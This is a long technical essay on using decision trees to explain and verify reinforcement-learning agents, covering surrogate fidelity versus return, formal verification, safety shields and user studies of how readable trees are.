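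$$\text{JSD} = H\Bigl(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Bigr) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i).$$

*J*ᵢ gives the share of each move between regions at stage *i*, ρᵢ is the weight of that stage, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the moves are. The score is 0 if the agent moves the same way at every stage. It is 1 bit if there are two equally weighted stages with no moves in common, because one move is then enough to identify its stage. The program keeps splitting as long as each new region raises the score by more than a set amount. It then divides the training period into time windows by the same method.

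For an agent learning to cross a maze over 750 episodes, this method produced 12 regions and 10 time windows. Two of the first three splits fell exactly on the maze's two walls, although the program had no information about walls. A graph of the moves between regions showed that in the sixth window the agent often got stuck below the upper wall. A lunar lander also needed only 12 regions, few enough for the researchers to describe each one, for example as low and central on the left. However, the tree omits whatever stays the same. Eight of the lander's 11 splits concerned horizontal position or speed, because vertical movement is mostly due to gravity and changed little during training.

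Other summaries present the map as the explanation. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) group states into a graph that explains a decision by showing what the agent will probably do next. They evaluated this method computationally, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the explanations grew linearly as the number of states grew exponentially.

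*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds a similar graph with a tree and labels it in plain language. It scatters artificial points evenly among fewer than 500 records of the agent, then grows a tree to tell the real records from the artificial ones. The tree's leaves enclose the clusters where real records are dense. The program chooses the tree's height by balancing accuracy against the number of clusters, and labels each cluster with phrases the user supplied, such as "moving left slowly".

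McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on 120 people recruited online, who saw a picture of the mountain car and had to find the matching region and predict the next action. With the labelled graph, 70% of the answers were correct on both, compared with 16% for the best rival graph and 3% for the one by Topin and Veloso. The paper's abstract gives 80% and 10%, but these figures cover only the 20 answers for each graph that took the longest. The rival graphs had no labels in words, so the labels may explain much of the difference. The study covered only three pictures from one simple task, but it suggests that people with no technical background can use a small graph of an agent's behaviour if its regions are labelled in words.

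In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of a tree. They convert an agent's log into sentences and have the model summarise the agent's strategy. They argue that trees and rules often fail when the state has many features or the agent sees only part of it. In their study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to selected clips of the agent's behaviour, but the study did not include trees. A language model can also write a fluent summary that is wrong, whereas anyone with the log can recompute the numbers in a leaf. The method still needs meaningful features, because somebody has to write the program that turns each state into a sentence.

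## Does what is true of the tree hold for the agent?

A surrogate tree can match its agent's actions (fidelity) without matching the agent's success at the task (return), or the reverse. Fidelity also depends on the states on which it is measured, and *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) includes the choice of states in its definition of fidelity.

For example, the three-leaf tree fitted to ten of the vehicle's wet-road records never predicts coasting, so its fidelity is much lower on dry-road trips. Each trip below starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 14 m/s and covers seven states.

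| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fidelity on the ten wet-road records | 100% |
| Fidelity on the agent's own dry-road trip | 43% (3 of 7 states) |
| Fidelity on the tree's dry-road trip | 57% (4 of 7 states) |
| Return on the dry-road trip | 50 for the tree, 56 for the agent |

Fidelity on the states the agent reaches when it drives measures how well the tree predicts the agent. If the tree drives instead, fidelity on the states it reaches measures how closely it follows the agent's policy. An accident investigator might check fidelity only on the states just before a collision.

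### A better pilot and a worse description

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) argues that researchers must choose between fidelity and performance. It builds on a 2004 argument by Zhou about ordinary prediction. When a black box makes a mistake, a surrogate can either copy the mistake, which improves fidelity, or correct it, which improves accuracy. Someone who wants to replace the black box should therefore aim for accuracy, and someone who wants to understand it should aim for fidelity. Zhou and Bewley both think a compromise serves neither purpose.

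Because of a fault, the example vehicle hits the obstacle if it starts 14 metres away at 12 m/s, for a return of −86. The three-leaf tree keeps braking and stops with 10 metres to spare, for a return of 4. The tree performs better, but anyone who used it to learn about the vehicle would conclude that the vehicle always brakes near obstacles, and would miss the fault. Bewley calls better performance "an actively bad result" when the aim is explanation, because it can hide the black box's limitations.

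The conflict is worse when the environment responds to actions. Policies can then be scored only by their return, not against a list of correct actions, and very different policies can get the same return. The tree and the agent also drift into different states after their first disagreement, so comparing their actions at the same time step may mean comparing them in different situations.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a corridor in which the best policy goes left and then makes a single turn to reach a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy in every state except the one with the turn, but gets no reward. A policy that always goes right matches the best policy in only one state, yet it reaches a reward almost as large at the other end.

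Bewley found a milder version of this in simulated traffic. The largest trees predicted the controllers' actions with over 99.9% accuracy on new data, but when the trees were used to drive, medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

If an explanatory tree earns much less than the agent on the same task, the two must differ somewhere that matters, so a low return can reveal a bad surrogate. Equal returns don't confirm that the tree is a good surrogate, because different policies can earn the same return. Bewley concludes that nobody should judge an explanatory tree by its return, just as nobody would field sports analytics software in a football match, but this is slightly too strict.

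### Fidelity in recent surrogates

In two 2026 papers, the surrogate with higher fidelity to the agent performs worse. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree and a logistic regression (a linear model that gives each action a probability) to a lunar lander agent. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* uses written rules to describe an agent, dividing each feature into either two or six levels.

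| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| ReShap, tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's return |
| ReShap, logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's return |
| Written rules, six levels | 80.2% | 10.10 (agent: 11.08) |
| Written rules, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 (agent: 11.08) |

*Textual Explanations* recommends the six-level rules for describing the agent and the two-level rules for replacing it, as Bewley would. Qian and colleagues instead treat return as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a replacement, but for explaining the lander, the tree is the better of the two descriptions, though both are rather poor.

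High fidelity can also be trivial. In two Atari games, ReShap's agents trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action in every recorded state, 173,506 of them in Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 in Road Runner. Each tree collapsed to a single leaf and matched its agent perfectly. These results don't help compare types of surrogate, and Qian and colleagues say they carry no information, but the one-leaf trees are quite informative as descriptions of the agents because they show that nothing on the screen changed what these agents did. The recordings were deterministic, so the agents' actions might vary more if they were sampled from the agents' probabilities.

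Fidelity also depends heavily on the features the tree uses. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to neural networks that steer a team of five drones. The trees matched the networks in 78.2% of states when they used the drones' raw observations, and in 97.9% when they used features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from nearby drones, although each tree then had about 1,800 tests.

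### How disagreements add up

Even 97.9% agreement leaves room for many disagreements on a long trip. If a tree matches the agent with probability *p* at each step, and the errors are independent, the probability of no disagreement in 200 steps is *p*²⁰⁰:

| Agreement per step | Chance of no disagreement in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

Errors are not independent in practice, because each state resembles the one before. A tree that puts a threshold in the wrong place is wrong at every step the agent spends between that threshold and the real one. If each trip has 200 steps, a fidelity of 95% could mean ten disagreements on every trip, or 200 disagreements on one trip in 20 and none on the rest. The share of trips without a disagreement could therefore be anything from 0 to 95%. When the tree chooses the actions, errors can also compound, as in behaviour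 cloning.

Where the errors occur also matters. If emergencies make up one state in 1,000, a tree that is wrong in every emergency can still have a fidelity of 99.9%. In the drone task, 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, but only 7% occurred when another drone was close enough to risk a collision.

There is a limit on the damage that holds without independence. Imagine that the tree and the agent start in the same state and face the same chance events. Until their first disagreement, their trips are identical. Any difference in how often they crash must therefore come from trips that contain a disagreement, so

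$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{crash}) \le P_{\text{tree}}(\text{crash}) + H\varepsilon,$$

where *H* is the number of steps and ε is the share of the agent's states in which the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal give this bound and point out that it is useless for their drones. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the last term is 4.2, and no probability exceeds 1. To keep that term to one percentage point over 200 steps, the tree would need a fidelity of 99.995%.

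They therefore simulated the original networks as well. A mathematical model based on the trees gave a 0.3% probability of a collision, and the networks collided in 0.2% of simulated episodes. The gap was larger for capturing all three targets, at 43.8% for the model and 48.2% for the networks. The tree-based model estimated the collision rate well, but the evidence that the networks rarely collide comes from the simulation, which could have been run without the trees.

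### What a proof about a tree covers

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy behaves acceptably in every state of some set, including states nobody has tested. According to Kohler and colleagues, a typical query is whether any state within given limits leads to an action within given limits. For example, the query might be whether the policy ever pushes a spacecraft downwards when it is close to the ground. If the answer is no, the policy is safe in that respect. Kohler and colleagues add that nobody knows how to design a set of queries that covers every risk.

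Trees make such queries easy because each leaf covers a box of states and assigns them all one action. For the earlier check that the vehicle never accelerates within 20 metres of an obstacle, a program only has to test whether leaf 3, the only leaf with the action "accelerate", overlaps the box of states under 20 metres. To do this, it compares two ranges for each feature. In a neural network, each hidden unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases to check.

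*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) uses this kind of check on a tree that controls heating and cooling. A program finds the leaves that handle uncomfortable temperatures, checks that each one's action is meant to correct the temperature, and edits any leaf that fails.

A program can also follow a box of states over time. Suppose the vehicle starts anywhere from 10 to 14 metres from an obstacle, at any speed from 13.5 to 16 m/s. All these states are in leaf 1, so it brakes. Under the same physics as in the earlier trips, its speed falls to between 5.5 and 8 m/s and its distance to between 2 and 8.5 metres. This new box is also inside leaf 1, so the vehicle brakes again and stops. These two steps of arithmetic prove that the vehicle stops safely from every state in the first box, even though there are infinitely many.

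If the range of starting speeds begins at 12 m/s instead, some vehicles slow to under 5 m/s and coast under leaf 2. The program splits the box at 5 m/s and follows both parts. The coasting part now includes a vehicle 2 metres away moving at almost 5 m/s, so the program warns of a collision one second later. No such vehicle can exist, because only those still moving at 8 m/s are 2 metres away. Boxes can contain impossible states like this, so a warning may be false, although a verdict of "safe" is a proof. Here the program only predicts the collision too early, since a vehicle that starts 10 metres away at 12 m/s does collide, one second after the predicted time.

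In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used this method on cart-pole trees. None of the trees with near-maximal return was proved safe for the full 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27. A high average return is therefore weak evidence of safety, although this result does not prove that the tree fails at step 28. König and colleagues then traced the possible failures back ten steps and started about half of the new training episodes from the states they found. This raised the average proof length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. In 53 of 60 runs on a version of mountain car, the same approach turned an unsafe tree into one that provably always reaches the top within 200 steps.

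These proofs matter because the trees are the policies that run. A proof about a surrogate applies only to the surrogate, not to the agent it imitates. Bastani and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to play a simplified version of Pong and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in 50 test games. When they verified the tree, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which its paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues note that it may have others. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

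Bastani and colleagues set out to produce policies that can be verified, so they use the network only to train the tree, which then serves as the controller. Bewley criticises this work for using a tree to prove properties of the network. That criticism doesn't fit their aim, but it does apply to anyone who keeps running the network and cites the proof about the tree.

A proof about the tree holds fully for the agent if both choose the same action in every state. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts neural controllers into trees with this property, and the conversion requires access to the network's weights. Confirming an exact match can be hard even with full access. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), checking whether a tree exactly matches an ensemble of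 trees is NP-hard. Someone who can only query the agent cannot check every state if the features are continuous.

### Explaining the safety system instead

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using trees to explain a shield instead of the neural network that controls the agent. The shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them.

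The shield relies on a model of the environment with a finite number of states. For each state *s* and action *a*, it calculates the risk of an accident within *h* steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

Here *P* is the probability of each next state *s*′, and the last term is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from *s*′. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows only the safest action.

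One tree sorts all the states into four categories: safe (every action is allowed), critical (some actions are blocked), dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (the accident has already happened). A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in a given group of critical or dangerous states. If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the program displays the most likely sequences of events leading from that action to an accident.

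The category tree is exact because the learning program can list every state in the model and keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one category. The trees are also much smaller than the shield. For a simulated motorway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes, while the category tree has 57 and the second-level trees average about 45.

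A shield would prevent the example vehicle's collision. When the vehicle is 10 metres from the obstacle at 4 m/s, the shield lets it coast, because it could still brake later. At 2 metres, coasting another second would cause a crash, so the shield allows only braking. The trees would correctly explain this intervention but not the earlier coasting, because the agent itself chose to coast. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the shield will intervene too late, and even a perfectly faithful tree will give the same wrong reason.

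### Using a surrogate to test the agent

Rudin objects that users of surrogates cannot tell which explanations are wrong. One reply is to test each explanation on the agent. Suppose a tree fitted to a longer log of the vehicle has a leaf predicting that the vehicle will coast near obstacles at low speed. An engineer can bring the real vehicle to 10 metres from a soft barrier at 4 m/s and see whether it brakes. If it stops, the tree is wrong about that state, but if it hits the barrier, the fault is real, even if the tree has low fidelity elsewhere.

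*ORCAID* (2026) automates a similar test. It extracts rules from an agent and mirrors them, for example by swapping left and right. It then makes the agent follow a mirrored rule instead of its own decisions. If the return rises, the agent was handling the mirrored situation worse than the original one. This result comes from running the agent, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate being faithful.

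Researchers can also put a limit on how often the tree and the agent disagree. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, do this for language models that make yes-or-no choices, using a framework called "probably approximately correct" learning. If a program picks a tree from a set of |*𝓗*| possible trees, and the tree matches the black box on all *m* samples, the standard bound guarantees a disagreement rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when

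$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

For trees with 15 tests, each chosen from 30 candidates, and 16 yes-or-no leaves, about 6,500 samples are enough for 99% fidelity with 95% confidence. Ozaki and colleagues extend the approach to trees that get a few samples wrong. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the user cares about.

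Separate trips by an agent can be independent even though consecutive states within a trip are not, so an observer can test the tree on whole trips. The observer fixes the tree, records new trips by the agent, and counts the trips on which the two ever disagree. If they agree throughout all 299 of 299 trips, the observer can be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1% of such trips, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This test needs only a log, and it works even if errors cluster within trips. If somebody has also proved that the tree never collides on such trips, the observer can conclude with the same confidence that the agent collides on fewer than 1% of them.

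A limit of 1% may still be far too high for a car. Ordinary trips also contain few emergencies, and testing those separately would require another 299 independent trips with an emergency, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

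## Do people understand trees better than other models?

A faithful tree explains an agent only if readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model, asking questions about it, and recording how often and how quickly they answer correctly. In most of these experiments, researchers used classifiers rather than models of agents, and the results depend on what they compared trees with.

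### Tables and rules

One of the early comparisons favoured "single-hit" decision tables, in which exactly one row applies to each case, over trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, tested tables, trees and rules on business students who had no experience with any of them. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured accuracy, speed and confidence.

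The example vehicle's policy can also be written as a single-hit table:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Road | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | At least 5 | Any | Brake |
| Under 20 | Under 5 | Any | Coast |
| At least 20 | Under 15 | Any | Accelerate |
| At least 20 | At least 15 | Wet | Brake |
| At least 20 | At least 15 | Dry | Coast |

Each row of the table is one leaf of the tree, so the two formats describe the same five regions and differ only in layout. The table puts all the conditions on speed in one column, which may make a case quicker to find. If that is why the students did better with tables, the result is evidence against drawing the regions as a tree, but not against dividing the states into regions. The advantage might disappear for larger models, because a table with 40 features needs 40 columns even if each row uses only five of them.

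Trees did better against rules in a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011. Fifty students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms, and generally found the trees more understandable. But the students only gave opinions and did not have to use the models to answer anything.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could correctly answer questions about the models. Each student worked with both kinds of model in random order. For the forest that predicts diabetes risk, the researchers compared a 31-node tree with a shorter rule list, using five questions about each. For example, students had to say how the model classifies a certain patient and which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

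The students answered more accurately with the tree, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.02). They had the most trouble with the rule list when a question depended on which rules could still apply. For one question, they had to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

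The vehicle's policy shows why rule lists can cause this difficulty:

1. If the distance is under 20 and the speed is at least 5, brake.
2. Otherwise, if the distance is under 20, coast.
3. Otherwise, if the speed is under 15, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, if the road is wet, brake.
5. Otherwise, coast.

The fourth line mentions only the road, but it applies only when the first three do not. To find out when the vehicle brakes on a wet road, a reader has to negate those three lines and combine the results, which gives a distance of at least 20 and a speed of at least 15. The tree shows both conditions on the path.

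Some of the tree's advantage may also come from how it was shown. Bastani and colleagues showed the tree as a diagram but the rule list as program text, and Piltaver and colleagues found that people strongly prefer a diagram to plain text even when both show the same tree. The questions also differed slightly between the two models, because Bastani and colleagues had to adapt them so that each had a single correct answer.

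### Questions about an agent

The same students also answered three questions about an agent that balances a pole on a cart. This time Bastani and colleagues compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, which is a collection of separate if-then rules. For one question, the students had to say what the model would do in a given state. The other two were about the whole policy. For example, the best action in this task should not depend on the cart's position, so the students had to say whether this was true of the model.

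The students did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three questions, a real difference could easily go undetected. The result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether trees of agents are easier to read than rule sets.

The questions were still useful because the answers revealed faults in the agent. Its action depended on the cart's position. Bastani and colleagues think this is because every training run started from a similar place, so position and velocity were closely related and the agent could use either one. The agent also treated left and right differently, probably because the pole usually fell to the left first. They warn that the agent might do badly from a different starting position. They also checked the correct answers for the tree and the decision set against the agent itself, and all of them were true of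 the agent.

### What makes a tree hard to read

Piltaver and colleagues studied only trees, but in much more detail. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 answered every question: 26 computing students, 19 experts in data mining and 7 other IT specialists. The first four tasks had correct answers.

| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Mean time |
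|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Work out the tree's prediction for an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for a different prediction, and which are irrelevant | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class, such as being unable to fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

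Almost everyone could follow a path to a leaf. People made about five times as many mistakes on the explain task, which is close to reading a counterfactual from the tree. It also took longer, partly because it needed more mouse clicks. Experts did much better than students on the harder tasks, with 96% correct compared with 83% on the explain task, and 89% compared with 64% on the discover task. The students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so people with no background in computing, whom the study did not include, might do worse still.

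The strongest influence on difficulty was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer. Finding out what the example vehicle does at 10 metres and 10 m/s takes two tests, while finding every situation in which it brakes requires reaching leaf 4, which takes three. On the classify task, greater question depth significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder in 16 of 18, but it did not reduce accuracy.

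The number of leaves mattered more than depth when people judged the tree as a whole. Participants rated how easy 11 trees were to understand, and the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with the tree's depth. The discover task, which requires scanning most of the tree, also depended more on the number of leaves than the other tasks did. The number of leaves therefore mainly determines how hard it is to understand the whole policy, whereas the difficulty of following one decision depends mainly on how deep its leaf is.

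Piltaver and colleagues suggest putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top, where the paths are short. One of their measures adds up the depths of the leaves, each multiplied by a weight:

$$C = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l\, d_l.$$

Here *d*ₗ is the depth of leaf *l*, *w*ₗ is its weight and *n* is the number of leaves. If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, *C* is the average number of tests per decision. For example, if 90% of the vehicle's states end in leaves 1 to 3, at depth 2, and 10% end in leaves 4 and 5, at depth 3, then *C* is 2.1. A designer who cares most about braking could give the two braking leaves more weight. With equal weights, *C* had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings and predicted them less well than the number of leaves did.

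People also found negated statements harder to check than positive ones. Negation slowed them down more than extra depth or leaves did, which fits the trouble Bastani's students had with the rule list.

In the last part of the survey, participants compared two versions of a tree side by side. A score of 3 means the version in the first column is much more comprehensible, and 0 means no difference.

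| Preferred version | Other version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

None of the trees in the survey had more than 11 leaves, and the largest in the study by Bastani and colleagues had 16, so neither study can show the size at which readers lose track. Trees fitted to agents are often much bigger. The tree that scored 20 out of 21 on Pong had 64 leaves, and Bewley and Lawry's lunar lander tree had 450. The animals were also a familiar subject, which the researchers chose so that nobody would be at a disadvantage. People generally do better on questions about subjects they know, so a tree of the same shape might be harder to read if its features came from a power grid.

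Trees can also be designed around what readers find difficult. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* reports an experiment with data on Crohn's disease in which modelling users' comprehension significantly improved their understanding and classification performance.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues could not run one on each of the roughly 40,000 policies they distilled. Instead, they measured how long a policy takes to compute one action and how many bytes its program takes up. These measures stand in for Lipton's two kinds of simulatability, a person's ability to follow a single prediction and to take in the whole model.

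The programs have to be comparable for this to work. Software libraries hide a model's calculations behind a short command, and when Kohler and colleagues measured policies in that form, small and large trees got almost the same scores. They therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every comparison, multiplication and addition written out in order. An unfolded tree is a set of nested if-statements. An unfolded linear policy for mountain car calculates a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity for each of the three actions, then picks the action with the largest sum.

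Trees are faster to work through than small neural networks but can take more lines to write out. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves needs only six comparisons for each action, but its program contains 63 tests and 64 actions. A network with eight inputs, four hidden units and four outputs needs 48 multiplications for each action, but its calculations fit on eight lines, plus a few more to choose the largest output. Piltaver and colleagues similarly found that people's speed on a single question depended mostly on the tree's depth, while their opinion of the whole tree depended mostly on its number of leaves.

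However, the operations that are hard for a computer differ from those that are hard for a person. A processor can multiply two decimals about as quickly as it can compare them, while a person can see at once that 18 is more than 15 but needs a calculator for 0.969 × 0.437. The time measure therefore probably understates how much easier it is for a person to follow one decision in a tree. The size measure can overstate how easy a network is to understand. Eight lines of decimals take up little space, but someone who reads them all may still have no idea what the network will do.

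### The evidence that papers cite

Kohler and colleagues defend their measures partly by arguing that the measures agree with user studies. They say such studies established the common belief that trees are more interpretable than linear models, oblique trees and neural networks, and they cite four works. Piltaver and colleagues describe one of these, Freitas's 2014 paper *Comprehensible classification models: a position paper*, as a review of the advantages and drawbacks of five types of model, and they class its approach as expert judgement. They class another of the four, by Martens and colleagues, with work that measures a model's complexity instead of surveying its users.

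*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* makes the stronger claim that human-subject studies have "consistently" found trees more interpretable than neural policies. Ringer and Tokic cite Freitas's position paper and Lipton's essay for this. Lipton's essay is a conceptual argument with no experiment, and in it he denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable. Freitas's paper is about classification models, not policies.

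People may still understand trees better than other models. They can probably predict an action faster from six comparisons than from 48 multiplications. But Huysmans, Bastani, Piltaver and their colleagues compared trees only with tables, rules or other trees, so their experiments do not show how trees compare with small neural networks, especially for understanding a whole policy.

Ringer and Tokic are more cautious later in their paper, where they accept that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for interpretability and that researchers still need user studies to validate it. They also cite Freitas for the point that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its features are clearer.

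### Features have to mean something

Running time and file size don't reflect what the features mean. Renaming "speed" to "F7" throughout a program would make it shorter and no slower, so by these measures the policy would become slightly more interpretable. Piltaver's participants thought a tree with meaningless names was less interpretable.

Qian and colleagues fitted trees to agents on two kinds of task, which makes the difference easy to see. Their lunar lander trees use physical quantities, such as speed and tilt. Their Ms. Pac-Man trees use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. Here is one path from each:

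| Step | Lunar lander | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical speed is −0.580, which is at most −0.05 | F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81 |
| 2 | Rotation speed is −0.050, which is at most 0.02 | F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97 |
| 3 | Vertical speed is at most −0.1 | F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08 |
| Action | Fire the main engine | Action 7 |

The two paths have the same form and length. A reader can tell from the left path that the craft is falling quickly and that the agent fires the engine to slow it down. The right path gives the correct action but no reason that relates to the game. It does not show whether a ghost was nearby or where the pellets were.

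Qian and colleagues also asked a language model to explain these paths by translating the numbers into a reason specific to the game. For Ms. Pac-Man, the model wrote that the agent chose action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. It had no information about what the features stood for, so it could only restate the path in a sentence.

Qian and colleagues gave fifty participants the feature values for four Ms. Pac-Man states and asked them to use a tree to infer the action in each. They recorded accuracy and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. This tests whether people can compare numbers and follow branches, which someone could do perfectly without learning anything about how the agent plays. The study tested only one tree and no other kind of model. They chose that tree partly because it had the clearest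 rules, so they assumed its clarity, which such a study could have tested.

It is also unclear how the questions relate to the published tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81.

One remedy is to describe the screen as a list of objects. Kohler and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that provide these lists instead of pixels, so a tree can test the position of a ball or an enemy. But somebody has to write the program that finds the objects in each game, and any object it misses is also missing from the explanation. The list for Pong has only 20 numbers, but Seaquest's has 180, Space Invaders' 188 and Breakout's 452. Each number may have a clear meaning, but a small tree can test only a few of them. Qian and colleagues plan to use models that process both images and text to give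 their features meanings, which would avoid the manual work but add another black box whose descriptions could be wrong.

### Neural-backed trees

In the neural-backed trees by Wan and colleagues, the network's features stay unnamed, and the tree's nodes get names instead. The method starts with an image classifier whose last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". The network scores a class by multiplying each of the image's features by that class's weight for it and adding up the results.

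1. A clustering program pairs the classes with the most similar weights, then pairs the groups, until they form a tree.
2. Each node above the leaves receives the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
3. For a new image, each node compares the scores of its branches and turns them into probabilities.
4. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree predicts the most probable class.
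5. Further training rewards the network for getting these path probabilities right.

The names for what the classes below each node have in common come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path lets the tree recover from a doubtful choice near the top. Suppose the top node gives 52% to "animal" and 48% to "vehicle". The animal branch is evenly split between cat and dog, so each gets 26%. The vehicle branch gives 95% to truck, which gets 0.48 × 0.95 ≈ 46%, so the tree predicts a truck. This makes the tree more accurate, but the prediction may lie outside the top node's more probable branch. In an ordinary tree, the reader can follow a single path to the prediction, but here the reader has to compare the probabilities of all the leaves.

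On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a neural-backed tree was considerably more accurate than a conventional decision tree built on the same kind of network's features. The neural-backed tree had an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 64.5% for the conventional tree and 75.9% for the neural-backed tree's original network.

The group names, which come from WordNet, are less reliable. The clustering groups classes that look alike to the network, and Wan and colleagues point out that a bird may look more like a plane than like a cat because birds and planes both appear against the sky. WordNet has no suitable noun for "things seen in the sky" or "things seen in water", so the program uses a broader category that misses what the group has in common.

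Wan and colleagues tested some of the names on images from classes that the tree had never seen, such as turtles. The node for animals and vehicles sent 74.8% of the images down the correct branch, and the node for carnivores and hoofed animals sent 67.8%. They present this as a success because the original network got only 66.1% and 51.4%. But guessing would get about half right, so for unfamiliar images the names describe only roughly what the nodes do, whereas a test like "Is *d* under 20?" describes it exactly.

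### Understanding and trust

Wan and colleagues used surveys to compare the tree's explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's prediction. They adopted the definition that a model is interpretable if people can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In the first survey, people saw explanations for three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to pick out the mistake. The explanations left out the final prediction, so a tree explanation might read "animal (90%), mammal (95%)".

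Participants gave 237 correct responses out of 600 with the tree and 87 out of 600 with saliency maps. Wan and colleagues describe the tree as nearly three times better, but picking one of the three images at random would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree helped only modestly, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The tree may be more helpful than these results suggest, because about 37% of the tree's errors happened at the last branch, which participants could not see.

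The second survey used images so blurred that people classified only 27.2% of them correctly without help. When they also saw the predictions and explanations of both models, they got 42.5% right. The two models disagreed on every image. Each was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the other 40%. People agreed with the tree in 52% of their responses and with the original network in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but the tree was right no more often than the network, so its accuracy did not justify the extra trust.

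In the last survey, the two models made the same prediction, and people chose which explanation they trusted more. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's. When the shared prediction was wrong, 73.5% did. A person who understood the explanation well should have become more suspicious of a wrong prediction, but this survey could not measure that because it only compared trust in the two explanations. The trust ratings collected by Qian and colleagues have a similar problem. A rating of 5 for a surrogate is desirable only if the surrogate is accurate about the agent, so a study of trust needs to include cases where the tree is wrong and check whether people trust it less.
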